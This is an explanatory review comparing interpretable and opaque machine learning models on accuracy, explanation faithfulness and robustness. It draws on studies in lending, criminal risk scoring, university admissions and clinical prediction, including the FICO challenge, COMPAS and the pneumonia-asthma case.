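People who understand a format equally well may still disagree about using it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four short formats for loan and fraud models: a compact formula, a "directional" rule and two point-based rules. For every format, between 92% and 100% of answers about a feature's effect were correct. Finance and risk staff chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a point-based rule in 29%. AI researchers chose a point-based rule in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Developers who judge readability by their own taste could easily choose the wrong format for the credit department.

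### Whether a transparent model helps people catch its mistakes

A common argument for interpretable models in high-stakes work is that people can see when the models make mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), running four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression model.

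In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Its predictions for each apartment were the same in all four versions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation. People first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

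As expected, people were best at guessing the model's predictions when it had two features and visible weights. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow this version significantly more closely than the others, even though the model's estimates were more accurate than their own. On the unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's errors.

The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole country and got much the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before and after seeing the model, and those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The fourth returned to the original design but showed some people a note that an apartment was unusual. With the note, the harm from visible weights almost disappeared.

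Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since people busy with the arithmetic may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the version with eight visible weights did worst on several measures. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced valuer might spot a strange apartment at once. Still, a bank can't assume that a readable model will make its staff better at catching errors. The third and fourth experiments suggest two simple precautions: asking loan officers for their own judgement before they see the score, and flagging unusual applications.

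In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable and opaque models on two real public policy problems. They asked people to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important feature and say how well they felt they understood it. The opaque models could be as explainable to people as the interpretable ones. One reason the researchers suggest, as in the apartment study, is that more information about a model can confuse its users.

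### Explanations added to SVMs and networks

In their second experiment, Herm and colleagues measured how much an added explanation can change people's opinion of a network by showing 98 students the brain scan network with five kinds of post hoc explanation, and once with none.

| What the students saw | Median rating |
|---|---|
| The parts of this scan that counted towards the answer | 6 |
| Similar scans and the network's answers for them | 6 |
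| The parts of this scan that did not count | 5 |
| Changes to the scan that could alter the answer | 4 |
| The parts of an image that the network generally uses | 3 |
| No explanation | 2 |

When explained with the right picture, the network got the same median rating on the scans as the tree got on the heart data, and a higher rating than the tree got on the scans. The students preferred explanations of single cases to explanations of the whole network. Herm later found a similar pattern among 271 prospective physicians doing a COVID-19 task. The type of explanation strongly affected their mental effort, speed and performance, and explanations of single cases were best overall.

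The ratings don't measure whether the explanations were true, because Herm and colleagues set out only to learn which types of explanation people prefer. A medical student would probably like a picture that outlined the tumour even if the network had based its answer on something in the corner of the scan.

#### When explanations disagree or mislead

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did. SHAP and LIME can disagree about the bank's small network, and LIME alone can give two answers for the same applicant, depending on how widely it varies its altered copies of that applicant. For a refused applicant with income 1.0 and debt 0.95, the fitted weights are 0.50 for income and −1.50 for debt if the copies vary by about 0.01 in each feature, but 0.05 and −1.04 if they vary by about 0.3.

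Income matters in the first explanation but hardly matters in the second, though the applicant and the network are the same. In this network, extra income raises the score when income exceeds debt and lowers it when debt exceeds income. The wider set of copies includes both cases, and the linear fit averages the two effects. The applicant would be approved with an income above 2.15, so the second explanation would be bad advice. A developer who accepts the software's default width may never see the first explanation.

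In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six post hoc explanation methods on real datasets and found that they often disagreed, for instance over which features mattered most. The data scientists they surveyed had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and often relied on rules of thumb.

A dishonest developer can go further and make the explanations misleading, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed. Both methods query the model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. A developer can therefore build a model that detects artificial cases and decides them fairly but decides real people's cases by race. The explanations, which come mostly from the artificial cases, then show harmless features. This matters more to a regulator who relies on a lender's SHAP charts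 than to a lender checking its own model, since the lender has little reason to mislead itself.

Explanation methods cannot answer every question a user might ask. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue in *What do algorithms explain?* that these methods can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of features that people understand. Depending on the model, that may be easy, hard or impossible. A customer who asks what really distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones is asking about the world, and even an accurate explanation of the bank's neural network may not answer that question, because the network could be wrong about borrowers.

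#### What developers gain

Defenders of post hoc methods can accept all this and still point to faults the methods have exposed. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to discover that their SVM was sorting posts by words in the message header. They also tested LIME on 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. For this test, they deliberately trained a classifier, built on features from a neural network, to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who said it might be relying on snow rose from 12 to 25.

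An explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful to a developer. If it suggests that the model relies on snow, the developer can test this by putting a husky on a snowy background. A refused borrower can't run such a test and has to trust the explanation. This difference explains much of the dispute between Rudin and the developers who find SHAP and LIME useful every day.

### What "unexplainable" means for a network

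Calling a large network "unexplainable" is accurate if it means that people can't run the network by hand or see its reasons in its weights. Slack and colleagues' participants struggled even with networks that were tiny by modern standards, and the students gave a bare network the lowest rating on both datasets. A forest of 100 trees or an SVM with hundreds of support vectors is also too large to run by hand or read directly, although the forest got high ratings.

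The word is wrong if it means that nobody can usefully explain a network's output. People in several of these studies rated such explanations highly or used them to predict what the network would do. High ratings don't show that an explanation is faithful to the network, so faithfulness has to be checked for each trained model and explanation method. For the refused applicant, the bank can change the income as the explanation suggests, run the network again and see whether the score moves as predicted.

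## Studies that measure several properties of the same models

To show a trade-off between two properties, researchers have to measure both on the same trained models. For example, a benchmark may find that large trees are accurate, and a user study may find that small trees are easy to follow. These results don't show that a bank has to give up accuracy to get a readable model, because the two studies describe different trees.

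### When one model beats another outright

Suppose a bank tests three trained models on the same applicants.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditions in a typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 82% | 68% | 4 |
| Neural network | 86% | 60% | 12 |
| SVM | 81% | 58% | 15 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The tree and the network both dominate the SVM, so the bank can drop the SVM whatever weights it gives the properties. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal, a concept that *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) applies to accuracy and fairness. The tree and the network are both Pareto optimal, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. The network is 4 points more accurate than the tree, but its robust accuracy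 is 8 points lower and its explanations are longer.

This result holds only for these three models and three properties. If the SVM lost the least accuracy in a recession, measuring that loss as a fourth property would make it Pareto optimal too. Measuring more properties makes it more likely that every model is best at one of them.

### Four model types on eight datasets

Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, made an early attempt to measure all of these properties together. They trained gradient boosting, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on eight tabular datasets, ranging from about 300 heart patients to 1.1 million US mortgage applications. They measured:

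- accuracy, and balanced accuracy, which is meant to give both classes equal weight
- fairness, as one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's
- explainability, as how closely LIME's feature weights matched each feature's effect on the model's confidence
- robustness to attack, as the average size of the smallest change a black-box attack needed to flip a decision
- robustness to shift, by testing on a different population, such as mortgage applicants from 11 northeastern states that the training data left out

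| Property | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | best on 7 of 8 datasets | good, seldom best | relatively poor | usually poor |
| Balanced accuracy | often among the worst | good | often good | better on large datasets |
| Match with LIME | often in the bottom two | usually second | usually best | usually worst |
| Robustness to attack | high | high | relatively poor | often worst |
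| Accuracy after a shift | smallest drop | larger drop | larger drop | larger drop |

No model type was best on every property. The neural network came closest to being outperformed by another type on all of them, since the random forest usually beat it on accuracy, agreement with LIME and robustness to attack.

Some of these rankings depend on how the researchers measured the property. LIME fits a linear model, so it suits logistic regression, which can be explained without LIME. The printed formula for balanced accuracy averages the shares of positive and negative predictions that are correct, whereas the usual formula averages the shares of actual positives and negatives that the model identifies. If the printed formula isn't a misprint, the second row of the table doesn't show balanced accuracy in the usual sense.

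The attack results seem to contradict Hazard and colleagues, who found logistic regression the most robust under their stronger attack. Yes-or-no features may explain part of the difference. A tree usually puts its threshold halfway between "no" (0) and "yes" (1), so changing a 0 to 0.3 has no effect on it, while the same change moves a logistic regression's score. Tree ensembles therefore get credit for resisting inputs that can't occur, such as a value of 0.3 for home ownership. Hazard and colleagues' attack kept the altered cases plausible.

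Fairness varied between models on the same mortgage data. The ratio of Black to White approval rates was 0.95 for gradient boosting and 0.25 for logistic regression. The second figure would mean that logistic regression approved at most a quarter of Black applicants, although lenders had approved 86% of them. This is very unlikely, so the ratio may have been calculated from refusals. Fairness can also vary within one model type. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examined decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin, and found that among those with nearly equal accuracy, some favoured women and others favoured men.

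Singh and colleagues did not test SVMs or single trees, and they based each robustness figure on only 20 cases per run. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) is much larger, with 326 models, but all of them are neural networks for images. It compares design choices, such as adversarial training, only on networks available in every version being compared, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the design choice.

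### Explanations under attack

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measures how attacks change both a model's decisions and its explanations on four cybersecurity datasets. Its robustness score is the model's average accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets. On phishing data, XGBoost (boosted trees) scored 0.98 under the ZOO attack and 0.36 under Square Attack. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. ZOO, like other gradient attacks, tends to fail on trees, so testing with ZOO alone would have made XGBoost look almost immune.

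Even when ZOO failed to change XGBoost's decisions, it changed the SHAP explanations. Rajhans and Khawarev's stability score compares the average change in SHAP values over all budgets with the change at the largest budget. The score is 0.5 if the change grows steadily with the budget, and about 0.06 if the full change already appears at the smallest budget tested. XGBoost scored between 0.06 and 0.16, so an analyst could receive the same correct alert with noticeably different reasons after a tiny change to the input.

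Random forests scored between 0.14 and 0.29. Each model's score is relative only to itself, so these scores don't show that the forests' explanations changed less than other models' did. The researchers attacked the neural network and the trees with different methods, so the study doesn't rank them against each other on robustness.

### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Retraining a model may change its explanations even if its accuracy stays the same. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) tested this in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, using data on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies. They trained each model 100 times to predict whether a shipment went by air or by land and sea, with a new random split of the data each time.

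| Model | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "air" | 75.8% (0.0) | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 84.3% (0.8) | 77.1% |
| Network, 2 hidden units | 83.3% (2.3) | 77.1% |
| Network, 8 hidden units | 84.4% (0.9) | 78.2% |
| Network, 3 layers of 64 units | 85.0% (0.9) | 78.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% (0.9) | 80.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 86.7% (0.9) | 80.5% |

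The smallest network was the least accurate model on average, and its accuracy varied the most from run to run. It has the same number of hidden units as the bank's example network.

For 20 of the runs, Balfaqih and Arief ranked the 47 features by their average SHAP values. Logistic regression's full ranking was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92 between runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. For the five most important features, however, the tree ensembles were more stable than logistic regression. The researchers scored the overlap between two top-five lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so lists that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. Gradient boosting averaged 0.80 and the random forest 0.76, but one of the small networks averaged only 0.38.

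The random forest therefore dominates logistic regression on accuracy and the stability of the top five. If stability is measured over the complete ranking, neither model dominates the other. A lender that tells customers only the main reasons for a refusal would care more about the top five.

The top five SHAP features also differed between models. The lists had an average overlap of 0.44, and one pair of models shared only one feature. The models probably relied on different features to reach similar accuracy, rather than the explanation method being at fault. Replacing a model's top five features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features.

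Stability also depends on how developers prepare the data. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compared four kinds of tree ensemble on three business datasets and found random forests the most stable. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, scored 0.93 for stability on staff turnover data, but only 0.69 when the researchers added artificial cases to balance the classes. This drop is larger than many of the differences between model types.

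### Short rules that resist small changes

A model can be both robust and briefly explainable when the classes are far apart. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) proved when this is possible for decision trees. A gap between the classes guarantees that some tree can classify every training case correctly and robustly, but that tree may be very large. For example, if the label depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to 20 questions is odd or even, a tree needs a size of more than 100,000 to reach even 60% accuracy.

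A short model is possible if a weighted sum of the features separates the classes with some margin. At least one question about a single feature then predicts the class better than guessing. A points system can combine several such questions, and the number of questions it needs doesn't grow with the number of features.

Moshkovitz and colleagues make the points system robust by moving every training case towards the other class. With a noise level of 0.05, a borrower who repaid and has income 1.0 and debt 0.5 enters training with income 0.95 and debt 0.55. The system gives points only for higher income or lower debt, so no change of up to 0.05 per feature could lower the borrower's score further. If the system approves the weakened application, it also approves every version within that limit.

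The study compared the points system with three other methods on 13 datasets. The table shows results for four of them. Size is the number of questions in the tree or the number of nonzero terms in the points system. Distance is the smallest change in the features that flips a correct decision, averaged over correct decisions, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Tree: size | Tree: accuracy | Tree: distance | Points: size | Points: accuracy | Points: distance |
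|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20.3 | 76% | 0.23 | 9.5 | 82% | 0.32 |
| FICO credit | 30.6 | 71% | 0.50 | 11.8 | 72% | 0.50 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 | 74% | 0.08 | 2.1 | 65% | 0.15 |
| Spam | 153.9 | 92% | 0.00 | 5.6 | 79% | 0.05 |

On the heart data, the points system dominated the ordinary tree. Of the four models, it was the smallest on nine of the 13 datasets and the most robust, or tied for most robust, on eleven. Its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the best on nine datasets, but 20 percentage points below the ordinary tree's on car ratings.

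The diabetes model is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer, because the larger class makes up 65% of that dataset. The constant model would also be perfectly robust and need no questions. A model can become simple and robust by ignoring the data, so accuracy has to be measured alongside simplicity and robustness.

Stronger evidence comes from one of the other methods, which trains ordinary decision trees to be robust. These trees were smaller than standard ones on 11 of the 13 datasets and at least as robust on all of them. Their accuracy fell by more than one percentage point only on the spam dataset.

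As with Yang and colleagues' theorem, lenders can't rely on the guarantee, because Moshkovitz and colleagues would have had to remove about 30% of the FICO cases to make the classes separable by a weighted sum. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that individual sparse, interpretable models tend to be fragile under attack. It suggests keeping several models of nearly equal accuracy and switching to another when an attack compromises one, although disclosing more models leaks more information about the training data.

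### Advice that becomes harder to follow

A refused applicant may care less about a short rule than about what to change to be approved, and robustness can make the required change larger. The bank's tree refuses an applicant with debt of 0.61 who, if their income is high enough, would be approved at 0.60. If the bank made the model robust to changes of 0.1 around this applicant, no change smaller than 0.1 could reverse the refusal. This would protect the bank against small lies, but it would also prevent an honest applicant from getting the loan by making a small improvement.

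Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured this effect on data about credit, income and criminal defendants. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with adversarial training at budgets from 0 to 0.3, then used several methods to generate advice for reversing decisions. They recorded the advice's cost (the size of the recommended change) and its validity (the share of recommendations that would produce the desired decision).

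For both model types, higher training budgets made the advice more costly and less often valid. On average, validity fell to zero at budgets above 0.2. Making the network deeper or wider didn't remove the effect. The experiments are stronger evidence of the higher cost than the theorems are, because the theorems limit the difference in cost but don't prove that the robust model's advice must cost more.

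Some change might still help even where validity was zero, because the methods searched with limited resources and may have stopped before reaching a more distant solution. Heavy adversarial training may also have produced models that gave almost everyone the same prediction, as the points system may have done on the diabetes data.

These results are compatible with those for trees. Robust training moves the decision boundary away from the cases, which can allow simpler rules but means a refused applicant must change more to be accepted. Whether robustness helps or harms explainability therefore depends on whether people need to understand the rule or change the decision.

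### Adding the properties into one score

Some researchers combine the measurements into a single number. *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that converts 23 measurements into marks from 1 to 5, averages them into scores for fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability, and averages those into a trust score. By default, each of the four properties counts for a quarter of the trust score. Users can change these weights and the thresholds for each mark, so the trust score depends partly on their choices, as with the experts' star ratings.

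The accountability score covers how the developer split the data into training and test sets, handled missing values, put features on a common scale and limited overfitting, and whether the model's factsheet is complete. These are useful checks of method and documentation, but none establishes who is accountable for a decision. The factsheet's contact information field is optional.

The published comparison covers two SVMs that detect cyberattacks.

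| | Accuracy | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Accountability | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SVM | 85% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Second SVM | 87% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

About half of the gap in trust between the two SVMs comes from accountability. The first SVM scored higher on accountability because its developer used 80% of the data for training instead of 90% and put the features on a common scale. It scores at least as well as the second on all four properties in the trust score, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. But the trust score leaves out accuracy, on which the second SVM is 2 points ahead. If accuracy is included, the order depends on the weights, although the test sets of 888 and 391 cases are too small to establish that the 2-point lead is real.

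The comparison doesn't show how SVMs rank against other model families, and the tool isn't well suited to ranking them. It tests the robustness of trees with one method and that of SVMs and logistic regression with others, so the same mark doesn't necessarily indicate the same robustness. Part of the explainability score is also a preset mark for each type of model, based on expert opinions in the literature. A ranking of families by this score would partly repeat those opinions, so it wouldn't be independent evidence for them.

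## Evidence from medicine, credit and criminal justice

A lender, hospital or court may lose accuracy by choosing a readable model, depending on its data. Rudin argues that the loss is usually small or zero, and that opaque models therefore seldom belong in high-stakes decisions. Researchers have since compared models on real records in credit, criminal justice and medicine, the fields where Rudin finds most of her examples.

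### Rudin's argument and the replies

When features are structured and meaningful, such as age or the number of missed payments, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, if developers prepare the data well. Rudin attributes this to large Rashomon sets, meaning that many different models predict about equally well. In Rudin's experience, readability can also matter more than the choice of algorithm. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

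The second half concerns post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a customer can't tell whether their own case is one of them. An explanation can also match the outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

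Rudin concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. "Black box" here includes any formula a company keeps secret, so even a logistic regression can be one.

An explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model, so the point about explanations is weaker than it seems. For example, the bank can check a claim about one input, such as "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt." Rudin objects that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. The bank doesn't know this with a decision tree either, though an applicant can look through a short tree for other options.

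Images and free text are the hardest cases for the empirical claim. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head of one sparrow with the head of another. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. However, as with KernelICL, people can't interpret the similarity measure the network learns.

Good interpretable models also take effort to build. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to create a medical points system by hand. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack the skills, but argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

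Another reply is that small gains in accuracy matter at scale. A lender that handles a million applications a year would make 10,000 more correct decisions if accuracy rose by one percentage point. Rudin's main proposal allows for this, since it would ban a black box only if an interpretable model performs as well. The dispute is then about how large the accuracy gap is in practice and whether anyone has measured it fairly.

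### Credit: the FICO challenge and later benchmarks

In 2018, FICO released about 10,000 records of home equity credit lines and challenged researchers to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. About half the borrowers did. According to Rudin, FICO told entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it.

A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe it in full in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. This "two-layer additive risk model" sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as past delinquency and length of credit history. A small logistic regression for each group gives a probability of default, and a final logistic regression combines the ten probabilities.

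Within a group, each feature adds points in steps. One feature is an outside risk estimate, where a higher number means lower risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four of the model's thresholds and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 risk points. An applicant with an estimate of 75 is below only the two highest thresholds and gets 0.269. The team didn't allow negative points for falling below a threshold, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

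The table shows test results for some of the models that Chen and colleagues compared. "Prepared" features are the same 23 features cut into steps. The network is the most accurate of the six designs they tried.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, prepared features | AUC, prepared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
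| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| SVM (RBF kernel) | 69.7% | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| SVM (linear) | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Single tree | 70.2% | 71.2% | 0.771 |

The additive model classified 7 more applicants per 1,000 correctly than the network, but accuracy typically varied by about 2 points between test folds, so it is safe to conclude only that the interpretable model was no less accurate. Preparing the features affected accuracy more than the choice of model family did. It raised logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 points and the network's by 4.7, while the best and worst models with prepared features differed by 2.6 points.

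XGBoost's 2.3-point gain calls for caution, because boosted trees choose their own thresholds and ready-made ones shouldn't help them much. The original version may have overfitted, or the team may have chosen the thresholds using data that included test cases. The team also had an interest in the result.

A much simpler entry won first place in FICO's empirical evaluation. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's explanation toolkit, describes the entry as two rules of three conditions each and reports 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model. FICO's evaluators showed data scientists an explanation without the model's predictions and asked them to predict the model's output. The data scientists' accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. A rule set this short is easy to apply but sorts borrowers into only two groups, which is not enough for a lender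 that sets interest rates by risk.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the original paper on the additive model, argues that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is interpretable on its own, perhaps after a little preparation. This may explain why the scores were so close.

Logistic regression performs less well in larger credit benchmarks. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and the best conventional method was CatBoost (boosted trees), with 0.750. Further experiments varied the amount of data and the share of borrowers who default, with every model on its default settings.

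| Experiment | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Large datasets, 15% default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| Large datasets, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

A small lender would lose almost nothing by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees, and would gain slightly if defaults were very rare. With plenty of data and more defaults, boosted trees' advantage grows to 0.054. Some of that advantage may come from a weak baseline, because Baesens and colleagues didn't split numerical features into ranges, a change that had raised logistic regression's AUC on the FICO data from 0.771 to 0.801. They also left out generalised additive models, so the benchmark doesn't test Rudin's claim about the best interpretable model.

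A credit model needs to predict the number of defaults accurately as well as rank borrowers, because banks set money aside according to how many defaults they expect. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, which amounts to 142 defaults it would fail to predict in a portfolio of 10,000 loans. CatBoost predicted 1.27 points too many. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points on average, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Baesens and colleagues point out that banks can correct these biases with a separate calibration step.

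### Reoffending: COMPAS against two features

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and US courts consult it in decisions on bail and parole. Its formula is secret. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that it would apparently be interpretable if the company published the formula.

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested how well COMPAS predicted new arrests within two years, using records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 45% were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time.

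| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, age and number of past convictions | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression, seven features | 66.6% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| SVM with a nonlinear kernel, seven features | 65.2% |

Two features were enough to match the commercial tool. The SVM result suggests that a more flexible model could extract little more from these seven features. A court with richer records might get a different result.

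Rudin describes an even shorter model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the same county's data. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS also proved that no other rule list better balances training accuracy and length. It took less than a minute, which partly answers the objection about effort.

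Models with few inputs also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-item form, most forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for a three-item form. A judge can also see that the rule list ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider the charge separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

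This is the clearest case for Rudin's rule, but the simple models are still wrong about a third of the time. Dressel and Farid found that their logistic regression, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Arrests are also an imperfect record of reoffending because they depend partly on where the police look.

### University admissions

*Comparing machine learning and artificial neural network models in psychological research* (Leitner, 2026) compared models on records of 4,155 applicants for a health sciences course. The models used test scores in subjects such as biology and chemistry, measures of reasoning and memory, and personal background to predict whether the university had selected each applicant. Logistic regression was 97.3% accurate, a random forest 96.1%, a neural network with one hidden layer 93.3% and a single decision tree 92.6%.

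The test set was a fifth of the data, or 831 applicants, so the models made roughly 22, 32, 56 and 61 mistakes. Logistic regression and the forest differ by ten mistakes on a single random split. The network overfitted, and Leitner did little tuning of any model, so this is weak evidence against networks in general.

Using admission as the outcome probably favoured logistic regression. The university selected people by its own criteria, apparently using many of the same test scores. If it added up the scores and took everyone above a cut-off, its rule was based on a weighted sum, which is what logistic regression calculates. A decision tree can only approximate that boundary in steps. The study would then measure how well each model reproduces the university's rule, and wouldn't show which applicants went on to do well in the course.

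The AUC of 0.80 that Leitner reports for the fully grown tree also looks wrong. Such a tree normally gives every applicant a score of 0 or 1, so its AUC is the average of its accuracy on selected and rejected applicants. With 92.6% accuracy and classes of nearly equal size, the AUC would be about 0.93.

### Predicting illness from patient records

The most cited evidence from medicine is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning methods in 71 studies from 2016 and 2017. The machine learning methods were mostly trees, random forests, neural networks and SVMs. The review excluded studies that classified images or signals.

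They then checked each comparison for five warning signs:

- The validation was biased or unclear.
- The developers selected variables by algorithm for only one of the models.
- They treated continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, differently.
- They gave the models different predictors.
- They corrected for rare outcomes in only one of the models.

The 145 comparisons with none of these signs showed no average difference in AUC between machine learning and logistic regression. In the other 137, which are less reliable, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 in the log-odds of the AUC. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, that lead would put machine learning at 0.85.

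The average difference of zero is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, so against a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.80, the average machine learning model could have an AUC anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83. The typical study was small, with 1,250 patients and 8 cases of the predicted outcome per predictor, which favours simple models. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer. Single decision trees did worse than the other machine learning methods throughout.

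Logistic regression was also often at a disadvantage. Only seven studies checked whether a predictor's effect was nonlinear, and better preparation might have improved the regression models, as it did on the FICO data.

More recent reviews of particular illnesses have much the same problems with study quality:

- *Stroke.* *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict when reopening a blocked artery will not help the patient. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, a spread that the reviewers attribute to small samples and overfitting. The averages come from different patients, so they can't rank the methods.
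- *Depression in people with diabetes.* Only 2 of the 14 studies in *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for depression in patients with diabetes* tested their models on outside data.
- *Cancer.* *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reports poor methods and small samples. It also cites a review that found negligible gains over regression in predicting breast cancer survival.

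Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, conclude that no method is best for all patient records and that hospitals would gain more from better data. They cite a study in which a random forest needed over 20 times as many cases per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. Their advice fits the credit results, where flexible models were also more useful on larger datasets.

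### The model that thought asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the 1990s in which a readable model revealed something that an accuracy test couldn't. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

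Another team trained a readable rule-based model on the same data. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The doctors on the project could explain why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that acted on it would send these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

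Testing on held-back patients could not have exposed this problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care. A model that rated asthma as protective would score better on the test than one that didn't.

The researchers could have deleted the bad rule from the rule-based model. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but they had no way to find it in the weights, and they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. So they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

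Caruana and colleagues later revisited the problem with a generalised additive model that also included pairs of features. They trained and tested it on data from 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model's plots showed the asthma effect and a similar one for a history of chest pain. A doctor could remove or redraw either curve.

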